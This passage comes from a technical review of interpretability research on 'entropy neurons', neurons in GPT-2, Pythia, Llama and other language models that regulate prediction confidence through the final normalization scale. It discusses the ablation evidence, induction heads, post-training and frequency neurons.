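Stolfo and colleagues also computed two quantities for every neuron in the last layer: $\rho$, which uses only the weights, and $1-\mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$, the share of the neuron's effect that disappears when the scale is frozen. The neurons with the highest $\rho$ had the largest shares, up to about 0.8. This result is in one way stronger than the comparison with random neurons, because it doesn't depend on the choice of six neurons.

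However, part of that link follows from the algebra. If a neuron writes only into the null space, $W'w$ is close to zero, so the loss barely changes when the scale is frozen. The direct effect must then be close to zero and the ratio close to 1, even if the total effect is tiny. Choosing neurons for their low LogitVar has the same consequence, so the six neurons' small direct effects per unit of length are to be expected.

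The neurons' total effects were not as small as their direct effects. On ordinary text, their activations varied enough, and their output vectors were long enough, to change the loss by changing the normalization scale. The weights alone could not have shown this. The result also answers the doubt about Gurnee and colleagues' experiment, because Stolfo and colleagues removed the model's own activations.

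The result also bears on Katz and Belinkov's guess. Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average, so a neuron that only added a constant bias would have a total effect of zero. The six neurons must do more than that, but they could also add a constant part, which mean ablation would leave in place. If that part lies in the null space, it would make the scale more sensitive to anything else written in the same direction, and this test would not show that the constant caused the extra sensitivity.

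### Why a ratio, and what it leaves out

Mediation analysis also offers an indirect effect, which here would be the change in loss when only the scale changes and the raw scores stay the same. Stolfo and colleagues decided against it because it would also pick out neurons that strongly boost one token and change the scale simply because their output vectors are very long. Suppose such a neuron has a total effect of 0.50, a direct effect of 0.45 and an indirect effect of 0.06, while for an entropy neuron these are 0.03, 0.006 and 0.025. The first neuron has the larger indirect effect, even though it mainly boosts a token. The ratio separates the two, at 0.1 for the first and 0.8 for the second.

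The ratio doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a neuron that barely affects the loss can score as high as one that affects it a lot. When both effects in the ratio are close to zero, small errors can produce almost any value. The ratio is therefore useful only together with the total effect or the change in entropy.

The ratio is also not a true share of the effect, because the two routes can push the loss in opposite directions. In the three-token example, the change of scale alone would lower the loss by 0.0141, but the direct route raises it, so the total drop is only 0.0119. Normalization therefore carries more than 100% of the effect, although the ratio is 0.80. If the direct route cancelled more than half of the scale's effect, the direct effect would be larger than the total and the ratio would be negative, even though the scale had the larger influence. A ratio near 1 is good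 evidence that the direct route matters little, but a ratio of 0.80 does not mean that exactly 80% of the effect goes through normalization.

Taking the absolute value of each change also hides whether the neuron raised or lowered the loss. A neuron that lowers the loss by 0.02 on half of the tokens and raises it by 0.02 on the other half has a total effect of 0.02, although its average effect on the loss is zero. So the test can't show whether an entropy neuron improves predictions, which depends on when the neuron is active.

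The total effect is averaged over tokens, so a value of 0.02 could mean a change of 0.02 on every token or a change of 2 on one token in a hundred. Stolfo and colleagues omitted outliers from their box plots for readability, so the plots don't show which is the case. The outliers could be the most important cases for a neuron that may protect the model from rare, confident mistakes.

The loss changes when the whole distribution becomes flatter, but also when the model shifts probability from one token to another, so it is not a measure of confidence. The evidence that these neurons change confidence without changing the prediction comes from other measurements. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found that entropy rose while the rank of the correct token hardly moved. In LLaMA2 7B, Stolfo and colleagues found that ablating such neurons changed the entropy but rarely the top token.

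Removing normalization provides further evidence for this mechanism. When Baroni and colleagues replaced it in GPT-2 Medium with fixed linear maps and fine-tuned the model, ablating the model's three strongest confidence neurons no longer affected the loss.

### What six chosen neurons can establish

Stolfo and colleagues chose the six neurons from a plot of norm against LogitVar, where these neurons stand apart from the rest. They give no threshold that others could use to select the same six. Even so, a few clear cases are enough to support the claim that GPT-2 Small contains neurons that work through the normalization scale. But the six are only 0.2% of the neurons in the last layer, and the test doesn't show how much the model relies on them to regulate its confidence.

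We also can't get that figure by adding up the effects of single neurons. The six share about a dozen directions, and the scale depends on the squared length of the sum of everything written there. If two neurons each add a vector of length 10, the squared length of their sum is 400 when the vectors point the same way, 200 when they are at right angles, and zero when they are opposed. The effect of removing one neuron therefore depends on what the others are adding at that moment, and only removing all six together would show their combined effect.

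The comparison group is also weak, because the 100 neurons were chosen at random and most of them probably had shorter output vectors than the six. A stricter control would use neurons with equally long vectors that point outside the null space. The plot of all final-layer neurons partly makes up for this, since it includes any such neurons and the highest ratios still belong to the neurons with the highest $\rho$.

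Later studies chose neurons by a rule. *INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) selected the 30 neurons with the lowest LogitVar in the last MLP layer, using no other criterion. It replaced all 30 activations with their averages at once while three open models answered questions about a passage. The entropy of the models' answers fell consistently, but doing the same to 50 random neurons from that layer barely changed it. The effect on entropy therefore doesn't depend on picking neurons by eye.

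However, Kuleshova and colleagues did not repeat the ablation with the normalization scale frozen, so their result shows that neurons with a low LogitVar raise entropy in this setting, but not whether they do so through normalization. In a model without a clear null space, some of the effect could be direct.

It is also unclear whether the definition should require a long output vector. Tighidet and colleagues dropped that criterion and chose neurons by LogitVar and $\rho$ alone, because the neurons in Llama-3-8B that score well on both have relatively short output vectors. Such neurons could still change the scale noticeably if their activations are large, or if the residual stream already has a large component in the same direction, but the study tested neither explanation. It measured how often the model copied a false statement from its prompt, and did not separate the neurons' direct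 effect from their effect through the scale. Without that separation, a neuron chosen by LogitVar and $\rho$ is only a candidate entropy neuron.

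## Do all language models have entropy neurons?

Researchers have reported candidate entropy neurons in several families of models, but the neurons' effect depends much more on normalization in some families than in others. After testing GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 Medium, two models from Pythia (a series built for research), Microsoft's Phi-2, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's LLaMA2 7B. In each model, a small group of last-layer neurons writes mostly into the directions with the smallest singular values. The models fall into two clusters according to how much of these neurons' effect disappears when the normalization scale is frozen.

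| Model | Normalization | Tokens in the test | Share of effect through the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | LayerNorm | 25,600 | about 80% |
| Phi-2 | LayerNorm | 12,800 | about 80% |
| LLaMA2 7B | RMSNorm | 7,680 | about 80% |
| Pythia 410M | LayerNorm | 25,600 | 30–40% |
| Gemma 2B | RMSNorm | 7,680 | 30–40% |

Normalization type doesn't explain the split, since each cluster contains both types. Model size and sample size don't explain it either. GPT-2 Small and Pythia 410M both use LayerNorm and ran on the same number of tokens, yet the share in GPT-2 Small is at least twice as high.

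### What a share of 35% means

Freezing the scale leaves about 20% of the typical change in loss in GPT-2 Small, but 60% to 70% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. These higher percentages don't establish that the neurons in Pythia and Gemma 2B act mainly on the logits directly, because the ratio $1-\mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$ is not a true share, and a value of 0.35 is consistent with quite different situations.

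If the direct route and the scale route always change the loss in the same direction, a ratio of 0.35 means that the scale route's effect is about half as large as the direct route's. If they always change it in opposite directions, the scale route's effect must be about 2.5 times as large, because the direct route cancels part of it. At a ratio of 0.80, the scale route's effect is 4 times as large in the first case and 6 times as large in the second. So the scale route clearly has the larger effect in GPT-2 Small, while either route could have the larger effect in Pythia and Gemma 2B.

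The same mechanism therefore seems to exist in both clusters, but in Pythia and Gemma 2B the neurons also have a substantial direct effect. A neuron with a large direct effect may favour some tokens over others, which an entropy neuron should hardly do. To decide whether to call these neurons entropy neurons, we would need to know how often ablating one changes the top token and how much it changes the entropy.

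The unembedding is one likely source of the direct effect. For models other than GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues defined the null space as the last 1% of singular directions, regardless of their singular values. The Pythia models that Xu examined lack GPT-2 Small's near-zero singular values, so a Pythia neuron can have the same null-space fraction $\rho$ as a GPT-2 neuron and still change the logits much more.

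Xu's later analysis suggests that these movements affect the most probable next tokens. For each text, Xu took the unembedding rows of the two most probable next tokens and measured the share of their difference's squared length that lay in the last 5% of directions. This share was several times 5% in all ten models, but below 5% for pairs of random vocabulary tokens. Most of the excess also appeared for pairs of frequent tokens chosen without regard to the text.

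A direct effect on the most probable tokens could explain Pythia's low share, but Xu did not test individual neurons. The share would also be low if Pythia's neurons changed the scale less, because their output vectors are shorter or their activations vary less. The share alone can't distinguish a larger direct effect from a smaller scale effect.

### Dropout and the size of the null space

Stolfo and colleagues suspect that architecture and training settings explain the differences between model families. They looked at one setting, dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training. A model trained this way can't rely on any single activation, so it benefits from storing information redundantly.

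Redundancy can create a null space. Suppose two coordinates of the residual stream, $a$ and $b$, carry the same signal, and the unembedding uses only their sum, so that some of the signal survives when one of them is zeroed. Adding 1 to $a$ and subtracting 1 from $b$ then moves the residual stream in a direction that affects the normalization scale but not the raw scores.

To test the idea, Stolfo and colleagues compared the unembeddings of two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout on the residual stream. The singular values were generally lower in the version with dropout, and the gap was largest for about the 10 smallest. This extra drop among the smallest values is more informative than a uniform drop, which could just mean that the weights were smaller overall. The extra drop changes the shape of the spectrum and resembles the dozen near-zero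 directions in GPT-2 Small.

However, a single pair of models is weak evidence, because without repeated training runs we don't know how much the smallest singular values vary by chance. The comparison also covers only the unembedding. Stolfo and colleagues did not report whether the version with dropout had more entropy neurons, or whether more of those neurons' effect went through the scale. A larger null space makes the mechanism easier to learn, but doesn't show that the model learned it.

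They also did not check whether the models at 80% differ from those at 30–40% in their use of dropout. They say dropout may encourage entropy neurons to form, but that models trained without it could have them too.

### Different studies pick different neurons

The answer to whether a model has entropy neurons also depends on the selection rule, and the rules differ considerably.

| Study | Output vector must be long | LogitVar must be low | $\rho$ must be high | Neurons chosen per model |
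|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues (GPT-2 Small) | yes | yes | no, measured afterwards | 6 |
| Tighidet and colleagues | no | yes | yes | about 6 to 14 |
| Kuleshova and colleagues | no | yes, the 30 lowest | no | 30 |

Tighidet and colleagues looked for entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They plotted each model's last-layer neurons by LogitVar and $\rho$, then chose the smallest set of neurons that stood out on both measures. They selected 12 of the 8,192 last-layer neurons in Phi-1.5 and about 10 of the 14,336 in Llama-3-8B.

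Tighidet and colleagues used larger null spaces than Stolfo and colleagues. For GPT-2 they used 40 directions instead of 12, and for each of the other four models 2.34% of all directions instead of 1%. They describe the boundary as a sharp drop in the singular values, but an identical percentage in four models looks more like a fixed rule. Enlarging the null space can only raise $\rho$. A random vector in GPT-2 Small would have a $\rho$ of about 0.23 with 40 directions and 0.125 with 12, so values of $\rho$ from the two studies are not comparable.

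The most important difference is the length of the output vector. The neurons that Tighidet and colleagues selected have unusually long output vectors in GPT-2, but in Llama-3-8B their output vectors are shorter than those of most other neurons. A search that required a long vector would therefore miss the Llama neurons.

The design of the MLP layer may be part of the reason. In GPT-2, a neuron's activation is a nonlinear function of one weighted sum of its inputs. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B use a gated design, in which the activation is a product:

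$$n=\mathrm{Swish}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two input vectors, and Swish is a smooth nonlinear function. Doubling $u$ and halving the output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves the neuron's contribution to the residual stream unchanged. Weight decay discourages very unequal lengths for $u$ and $w_{\text{out}}$, but the length of $w_{\text{out}}$ alone still doesn't determine the size of the contribution. A better criterion would multiply that length by the typical variation of the activation, because rescaling doesn't change the product.

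The LLaMA2 7B result doesn't depend on the length criterion. Stolfo and colleagues plotted $\rho$ for neurons in the last layer against the share of each neuron's effect that passes through the normalization scale, and a group with high values on both stood out from the rest. No such measurement exists for the Llama-3-8B neurons. Even in Tighidet and colleagues' test of copying from the prompt, the selected neurons differed less clearly from random ones in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B than in the other models.

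### Do entropy neurons change after post-training?

Developers usually turn a pretrained base model into an assistant by post-training it on instructions and on judgements of its answers. Post-training often changes a model's confidence, and post-trained models tend to be overconfident. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines whether changes in entropy neurons could be the cause.

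One study compared base models with their post-trained versions in the Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. In each model, it selected the 10 neurons with the lowest LogitVar among the 25% of last-layer neurons with the longest output vectors. Between 8 and 10 of these 10 were the same before and after post-training. Two sets of 10 picked at random from thousands of neurons would almost never share even one.

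For the shared neurons, Du and colleagues also divided the length of the output vector by the logarithm of LogitVar, ignoring the sign. The average ratio for all the selected neurons was 0.088. Post-training changed the shared neurons' ratio by less than 1% of that average in four of the five comparisons and by about 2% in Llama-2-7B. They conclude from this that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

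Post-training left the output weights of these neurons almost unchanged, so the data support only the conclusion that it did not create a new set of neurons with these properties. But the distributions of length and LogitVar over the whole last layer also looked very similar before and after, so the high overlap may reflect how little post-training changes the last layer in general.

Du and colleagues also compared only weights, but a neuron's effect on confidence depends on its activation as well. In the earlier example, a neuron adds a null-space vector of length 200, which lowers the top token's probability from 87% to 81%. If post-training changes the earlier layers so that the neuron's activation halves, the added vector has length 100, the scale rises only from 10 to 10.63, and the top token's probability is 85%. The model has become more confident in this prediction, but LogitVar and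 the length of the neuron's output vector are the same as before, because neither the output vector nor the unembedding has changed.

Baroni and colleagues found the same confidence neurons in the original GPT-2 models and in copies that they fine-tuned without removing normalization. Ablating these neurons had a weaker effect after fine-tuning, perhaps because the null space of the unembedding had changed. This was ordinary fine-tuning on text, not training as an assistant, but it shows that neurons found in two models don't necessarily have equally strong effects in both.

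Du and colleagues' choice of neurons is also a problem. They require a long output vector, which would exclude neurons like those that Tighidet and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies may therefore have examined different neurons under the same name. Ruling out a role for entropy neurons in post-training would require ablating them in a model before and after post-training, on the same texts, and comparing the changes in entropy.

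### Models that cap their logits

Google's second generation of Gemma models adds a step after the unembedding that could change how entropy neurons work. (Gemma 2B, in the table above, belongs to the first generation.) According to *Gemma 2* (2024), these models pass every final logit $z$ through

$$z_{\text{capped}}=30\,\tanh(z/30),$$

which keeps it between −30 and 30. For small logits this changes little: 5 becomes 4.95 and 3 becomes 2.99. Large logits shrink much more, so that 40 becomes 26.1 and 30 becomes 22.8.

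With a cap, a larger normalization scale no longer always lowers confidence. For example, two tokens with raw logits of 40 and 30 are 3.25 apart after the cap, so the first is 26 times as likely as the second. If an entropy neuron increases the scale by a factor of 1.233, the raw logits fall to 32.4 and 24.3. The cap compresses these lower values less, leaving them 3.71 apart. The first token is now 41 times as likely as the second, so the model is more confident in its choice between them. At raw logits of 5 and 3, the same change of scale would lower confidence almost as much as it would without a cap.

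Capping the logits also means that adding the same constant to every raw logit can change the output probabilities. Adding 25 to raw logits of 5 and 3 reduces the gap after the cap from 1.96 to 0.88. Without the cap, the gap would stay at 2. A neuron that raises all raw logits equally could therefore lower confidence without changing the normalization scale. The usual analysis would miss this effect because it subtracts the average row from the unembedding before computing the null space.

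How much this matters depends on how large the raw logits are. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) provides indirect evidence that the cap's curvature is noticeable in Gemma 2. It used a geometric formula to predict the largest effect that certain interventions on a model's hidden state could have on its output. The formula's median error was 28% in Gemma 2, compared with 2.1% to 5.6% in models without a cap, and removing Gemma 2's cap eliminated most of the difference. But the interventions did not target entropy neurons. Du and colleagues included a Gemma 2 model in their experiments on refusing harmful requests, but not in their analysis of confidence.

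### Mixture-of-experts and larger models

Mixture-of-experts models replace a single MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Herbst, Wermter and Lee, in *The Expert Strikes Back*, call this design the dominant choice for scaling language models. They found that neurons in experts mix fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in ordinary MLP layers, but they did not study entropy neurons.

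An entropy neuron inside an expert could act only on the tokens routed to that expert. To regulate confidence on all tokens, the model would need such neurons in many experts, or in an expert that processes every token. The router could also help regulate confidence by sending uncertain tokens to experts that write more into the null space. Mean ablation would also be harder to interpret. Averaging a neuron's activation over all tokens would include many zeros from tokens that never reached its expert, while averaging over only the tokens that did reach it would hide any effect of the router's choice.

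No published study appears to have tested for entropy neurons in a mixture-of-experts model, in a model with capped output logits, or in any model with more than about 8 billion parameters. Frontier models are therefore untested. Outside researchers can't run the tests on models whose weights are private, because LogitVar, $\rho$ and the ablations all require access to the model's internals.

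## When do entropy neurons act, and do they improve predictions?

The best-studied entropy neurons are especially active when text repeats. They lower the loss on confident mistakes and slightly raise it on correct predictions. They therefore improve a model's predictions overall only if the model is wrong often enough when they are active.

### Small costs and large savings

Stolfo and colleagues examined how neuron 2378, one of the strongest of the six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, affects the loss on individual tokens. They clipped its activation, replacing it with its mean wherever it exceeded the mean. Without the neuron's strong responses, the loss fell slightly on tokens the model had predicted correctly and rose on tokens where the model had confidently expected something else. They call the neuron's behaviour hedging.

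In one example from C4 web text, GPT-2 Small confidently predicted "otherapy" after the token "Mes", which would make "Mesotherapy", but the text continued differently. Neuron 2378 was active at that position, which spread the probability more widely and reduced the loss on the actual next token. Clipping the strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B, number 3228 in the last layer, similarly reduced entropy significantly, raised the loss on wrong predictions and lowered it on correct ones.

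We should expect this pattern from any neuron that increases the normalization scale. If a factor $\beta$ multiplies all logits, the loss on the correct token $c$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\beta}=\sum_k p_k z_k - z_c$$

A larger scale means a smaller $\beta$. It lowers the loss if the correct token's logit is below the average logit, weighted by the model's probabilities, and raises the loss if it is above. The earlier example, with logits of 5, 3 and 1 and a scale that grows by a factor of 1.233, gives these losses:

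| Token that comes next | Model's probability before | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 87% | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Second | 12% | 2.14 | 1.83 |
| Third | 2% | 4.14 | 3.46 |

A neuron that fired at random would produce the same pattern of small increases and large decreases in loss, so the pattern isn't evidence that a neuron improves predictions. In the example, if the model's probabilities are accurate, the larger scale raises the average loss by 0.013 nats. It lowers the average loss only if the model is overconfident enough that the most likely token, which it gives a probability of 87%, is correct less than about 84% of the time, assuming the other two tokens keep their relative frequencies. A useful entropy neuron must therefore be more active where the model is overconfident.

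There is some evidence that entropy neurons meet this condition. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that mean-ablating any of the three strongest confidence neurons raised the average loss. The neurons' responses to particular texts therefore improve predictions overall, but the result doesn't show which texts benefit.

### What happens when a text repeats itself

Repetition makes language models very confident, so it is a natural place to look for entropy neurons acting. If a text mentions "Ms. Okafor" and later has "Ms." again, a model will give "Okafor" a high probability. This is due in large part to attention heads called induction heads. At the second "Ms.", such a head attends to the token that followed the first one and makes the model more likely to predict it again. The head can find that token because an earlier head has copied information about each token to the position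 after it.

To study this setting, Stolfo and colleagues built 200-token inputs by repeating 100 tokens of C4 text once. Over many such inputs, GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy dropped sharply in the second copy, and the average activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. Entropy neurons had some of the largest activation changes of all last-layer neurons in both GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B.

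Stolfo and colleagues then clipped one neuron at a time during the second copy, at its mean activation from the first copy. Clipping neuron 2378 lowered the entropy by up to 70%, so this neuron's response had made the model much less certain of its copying. Clipping neurons 584 and 2123 slightly raised the entropy, so their responses to the repetition had made the model more confident. These two neurons may shrink the scale by cancelling some of what is already in the null space, but the researchers did not test this.

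The 70% reduction is relative to an entropy that is already low. A fall from 0.30 to 0.09 nats would be a 70% reduction, but so would a fall from 3.0 to 0.9 nats, which would change the predictions much more. The 70% figure is also the largest reduction at any position, not the average.

In this experiment, the second copy repeats the first exactly, so when the model copies correctly, lowering its confidence can only increase the loss. The benefit has to come from ordinary text, where repetitions end and a model that is sure of the next copied token can be badly wrong.

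Stolfo and colleagues therefore also selected 1,000 C4 sequences in which a string of six tokens occurs twice. They left out strings with duplicate tokens, which would make the repetition trivial. Neuron 2378 again had the largest effect of the six neurons, but clipping it lowered the entropy by at most 20%. The neuron's activation keeps rising over a long repetition, and six tokens leave little room for that rise.

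Neuron 2870, by contrast, fires strongly on the first few repeated tokens and then becomes less active. It also raises the entropy, which makes sense at the start of an apparent repetition because a different name could follow a second "Ms." By the tenth matching token, the match is much less likely to be a coincidence. This timing is some evidence that an entropy neuron can be active where uncertainty is most warranted, although the study did not measure how overconfident the model would be at each position without the neuron.

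### How induction heads activate entropy neurons

A neuron could become active during repetition without any help from induction heads. To test for a causal link, Stolfo and colleagues switched off the three strongest induction heads in GPT-2 Small (L5H1, L5H5 and L6H9). L5H1 is head 1 in layer 5, counting from zero. Attention heads often attend to the first token when the pattern they respond to is absent, so the researchers forced each head to attend only to that token. This prevents the head from copying but keeps its output within its normal range.

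Switching off L5H1 alone reduced the mean activation of neuron 2378 from about 9 to about 4 in the repeated text. Switching off L5H5 or L6H9 alone made little difference, but switching them off together with L5H1 brought the activation close to its level in the first copy. As a control, the experimenters switched off six other heads from layers 5 and 6, which also attend mostly to the first token but don't perform induction. Switching these off had little effect, alone or in combination.

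Neurons 584, 2123 and 2910 responded much like neuron 2378. For neuron 2870, switching off L5H1 lowered the activation on the first few repeated tokens but raised it afterwards. L5H1 therefore contributes to this neuron's unusual timing by helping to activate it at the start of a repetition and suppressing it later.

The neurons could be responding to the particular token that a head copies, or to a general sign that the text is repeating. Stolfo and colleagues tested this by replacing a head's output with its average over the second copy, which removes information about individual tokens but keeps whatever the head adds throughout a repetition. Averaging L5H1's output in this way lowered the activation of neuron 2378 only from about 9 to about 8, so most of the head's influence on the neuron doesn't depend on which token it copies.

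This general signal is not enough by itself. Adding the same average output during the first copy, where nothing repeats, barely changed the neurons' activations. Something else must also be present, perhaps a signal from heads that detect duplicate tokens.

The induction heads affect the neurons mostly indirectly. Only one of the six neurons, 2870, received a strong direct contribution from them. For the other five, the direct contribution was not especially strong and often pushed the activation in the wrong direction. MLP layers 8 to 10 and one head in the last layer contributed more to these five. These components probably convert the induction heads' output into a signal that activates the neurons, but Stolfo and colleagues did not trace the full path.

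These experiments don't show whether the neurons respond to repetition or to high confidence. Switching off L5H1 makes the model worse at copying and therefore less confident, so a neuron that tracked confidence would also become less active. Averaging one head's output doesn't distinguish these explanations either, because the other induction heads can still make the model confident. A better test would use texts where the model is equally confident for another reason, such as a well-known quotation that appears only once.

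### When correct answers look uncertain

Models also copy from earlier text when they answer questions about a document they have just read. Kuleshova and colleagues used this setting to test the link between induction heads and entropy neurons in three newer open models. Among correctly answered questions about a passage, they selected the one-third of cases with the most active induction heads. Mean-ablating the five strongest induction heads made the entropy neurons less active in a typical case in all three models, while ablating five random heads had almost no effect.

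Induction heads therefore lower the entropy by raising the probability of the copied answer, but also raise it by activating entropy neurons. Ablating the induction heads raised the entropy overall, so the lowering effect is stronger. The ablation also raised the loss on the correct answers.

Kuleshova and colleagues argue that entropy neurons make entropy a poor detector of hallucinations (here, statements that the supplied document doesn't support). Copying a correct answer from the document activates these neurons, which can give the answer high entropy, as if the model were guessing. They therefore multiply the entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are, so a response that copies a lot gets a lower uncertainty score.

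They judge such scores by AUROC, the chance that a hallucinated response scores higher than a faithful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On one-sentence news summaries, the best version of their score had a higher AUROC than the maximum entropy in all six models, by 0.01 to 0.06. On questions about a passage, its AUROC ranged from 0.01 below to 0.05 above that of the average entropy.

These gains are weak evidence that entropy neurons cause the problem. The activity of the induction heads alone detects hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73 in four tests, so adding it to the score could help even if the model had no entropy neurons. A direct test would be to ablate the entropy neurons and check whether entropy then detects hallucinations better.

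The ablations were also limited to correct answers, so there were no confident mistakes for hedging to prevent. To learn whether hedging helps, we also need cases where copying gives a wrong answer.

### Prompts that contradict what the model knows

In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) built a set of prompts where copying conflicts with a model's stored knowledge. They recorded each model's answers to thousands of factual queries, whether or not the answers were true. For each query, they chose the three contradictory answers of the right kind to which the model assigned the lowest probability. Each prompt states one of these answers and then repeats the start of the sentence, as in "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". This gives about 10,000 prompts per model.

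An answer counts as contextual if it repeats the false statement ("Japanese") and as stored if it matches the model's original answer ("English"). Any other answer counts as neither. The models gave the contextual answer to most prompts.

In their later experiment on entropy neurons, Tighidet and colleagues mean-ablated the selected neurons in five models and counted how many answers changed category. As a baseline, they did the same with 100 equally large random sets of other neurons. If entropy neurons restrain copying, ablating them should move answers towards the context. The table shows the results, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

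| Model | Answers that changed category | Percentile among random sets | From neither to contextual | From stored to contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 99 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 99 | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 98 | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 92.5 | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 91 | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |

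In Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, few or none of the random sets changed as many answers as the entropy neurons did. The evidence is weaker for Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B, where roughly 8 or 9 of the 100 random sets changed at least as many.

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context, but their results don't show that these neurons generally protect stored knowledge from a contradictory prompt. In four of the five models, the clearest shift to the contextual answer started from answers that were neither contextual nor stored. Shifts from stored to contextual answers were more common than the average for random neurons only in Mistral-7B and, slightly, in Phi-1.5, and were less common in the other three models.

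The categories make this comparison somewhat imprecise. After a false statement that Harney County has its capital in Taiwan, Llama-3-8B answered "Burns", the real county seat. This counts as "neither" because it matches neither the false statement nor the model's original answer, "Oregon". Some shifts from "neither" to contextual answers may therefore replace stored knowledge.

A bigger problem is that the percentages refer to groups of very different sizes. In Llama-3-8B, more than 9% of the answers in the "neither" group changed category, but only 0.5% of all answers did, so the group contained at most about 2% of the answers. With 10,000 prompts, the 6.2% in the table is therefore at most 14 answers.

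Meanwhile, about 0.4% of Llama-3-8B's contextual answers, a much larger group, changed to something else. If more than about three quarters of the original answers were contextual, ablating the neurons moved more answers away from the context than towards it, which would mean that the neurons slightly encouraged copying overall.

### Rescaling cannot explain the changed answers

Tighidet and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Rescaling the raw scores alone can't change a greedy answer, because it leaves their ranking the same. So even a clear shift towards the context would not show that entropy neurons restrain copying by lowering confidence.

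Except for any caused by rounding errors, the changed answers in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B must come from the neurons' direct effect on the raw scores. In GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B, the LayerNorm bias could also have reversed some near ties, and the experiment did not separate the two causes.

A direct effect is plausible, since in most models even the directions with the smallest singular values affect the logits. When Tighidet and colleagues set the neurons in Llama-3-8B to unusually high activations instead of their averages, 99.5% of the answers changed category. Rescaling could not have caused this, so the selected neurons can have a large direct effect, though activations that high may be rare in ordinary text.

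The replacement value also matters for smaller changes. Using the median instead of the mean reduced the share of changed answers in Llama-3-8B from 0.5% to 0.1%, and 16 of the 100 random sets then changed at least as many answers. In Phi-1.5, using the median made little difference.

To test whether lower confidence reduces copying, an experiment would have to measure the probability of the answer copied from the context, or sample answers according to their probabilities. Suppose a model gives the copied answer a probability of 87%, and an entropy neuron lowers this to 81% without changing the ranking of answers. Greedy decoding returns the copied answer in both cases, but with sampling, the share of other answers rises from 13% to 19%.

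## Which confidence-regulating components work without the normalization?

Token frequency neurons should be able to change a model's confidence without the final normalization, because they act directly on the logits, making common tokens more or less likely relative to rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in the last MLP layer of Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, but nobody appears to have tested them in a model without normalization. Models also adjust their confidence before the last layer, though it is unclear how much of this depends on normalization.

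### Falling back on token frequencies

A model with no information about the next token would minimize its expected loss by giving every token a probability equal to its frequency in the training text. Stolfo and colleagues looked for signs of this fallback in Pythia 410M, whose training corpus was public. For 10,000 tokens, they compared the entropy of the model's prediction with its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the corpus frequencies,

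$$D=\sum_k P_{\text{freq}}(k)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{freq}}(k)}{P_{\text{model}}(k)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are equal. Predictions with higher entropy tended to have a lower divergence. This correlation is weak evidence, since flattening a sharply peaked distribution usually brings it closer to any broad one.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found stronger evidence. They searched for a single vector $d$ that the unembedding maps to the logarithms of the token frequencies. In 14 models, from Pythia 410M to Llama 3.1 405B, the best-fitting vector explained 75% to 92% of the variance in log frequency. They then split the normalized final state into $\lambda d$ and a remainder at right angles to $d$, which gives

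$$P_{\text{model}}(k)\;\propto\;P_{\text{freq}}(k)^{\lambda}\,L(k)$$

approximately, where $L(k)$ comes from the remainder. At $\lambda=0$ this frequency term has no influence, and at $\lambda=1$ it has its full weight.

In Llama models run on 200 Wikipedia passages, $\lambda$, the weight of the frequency term, fell as a passage went on. It stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens, and jumped back up when they switched to a different article partway through. So $\lambda$ depends on how much the context helps the model, not simply on the context's length.

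### Measuring an effect through frequency

To find neurons that use this fallback, Stolfo and colleagues defined a direction in the space of logits. Its entry for token $k$ is the token's log frequency minus the average over the vocabulary:

$$v_k=\log P_{\text{freq}}(k)-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_j\log P_{\text{freq}}(j)$$

Adding $c\,v$ to the logits multiplies each token's probability by $P_{\text{freq}}(k)^c$, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With $c=0.5$, if one token is 100 times as common as another, the ratio of its probability to the other's increases by a factor of 10.

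The test resembles the one for entropy neurons, but holds the logits' component along $v$ fixed instead of the normalization scale. Mean-ablating neuron $i$ changes the logits from $z$ to $z^{-i}$. The experimenters then restore the original component along $v$:

$$\tilde z^{-i}=z^{-i}+\frac{(z-z^{-i})\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

The total effect, TE, is defined as before. $\mathrm{DE}_{\text{freq}}$, the part of the effect outside the frequency direction, is the average change in loss from $z$ to $\tilde z^{-i}$. The ratio $1-\mathrm{DE}_{\text{freq}}/\mathrm{TE}$ is high if restoring the component along $v$ removes most of the neuron's effect. As in the entropy-neuron test, this ratio is not a true share of the total effect.

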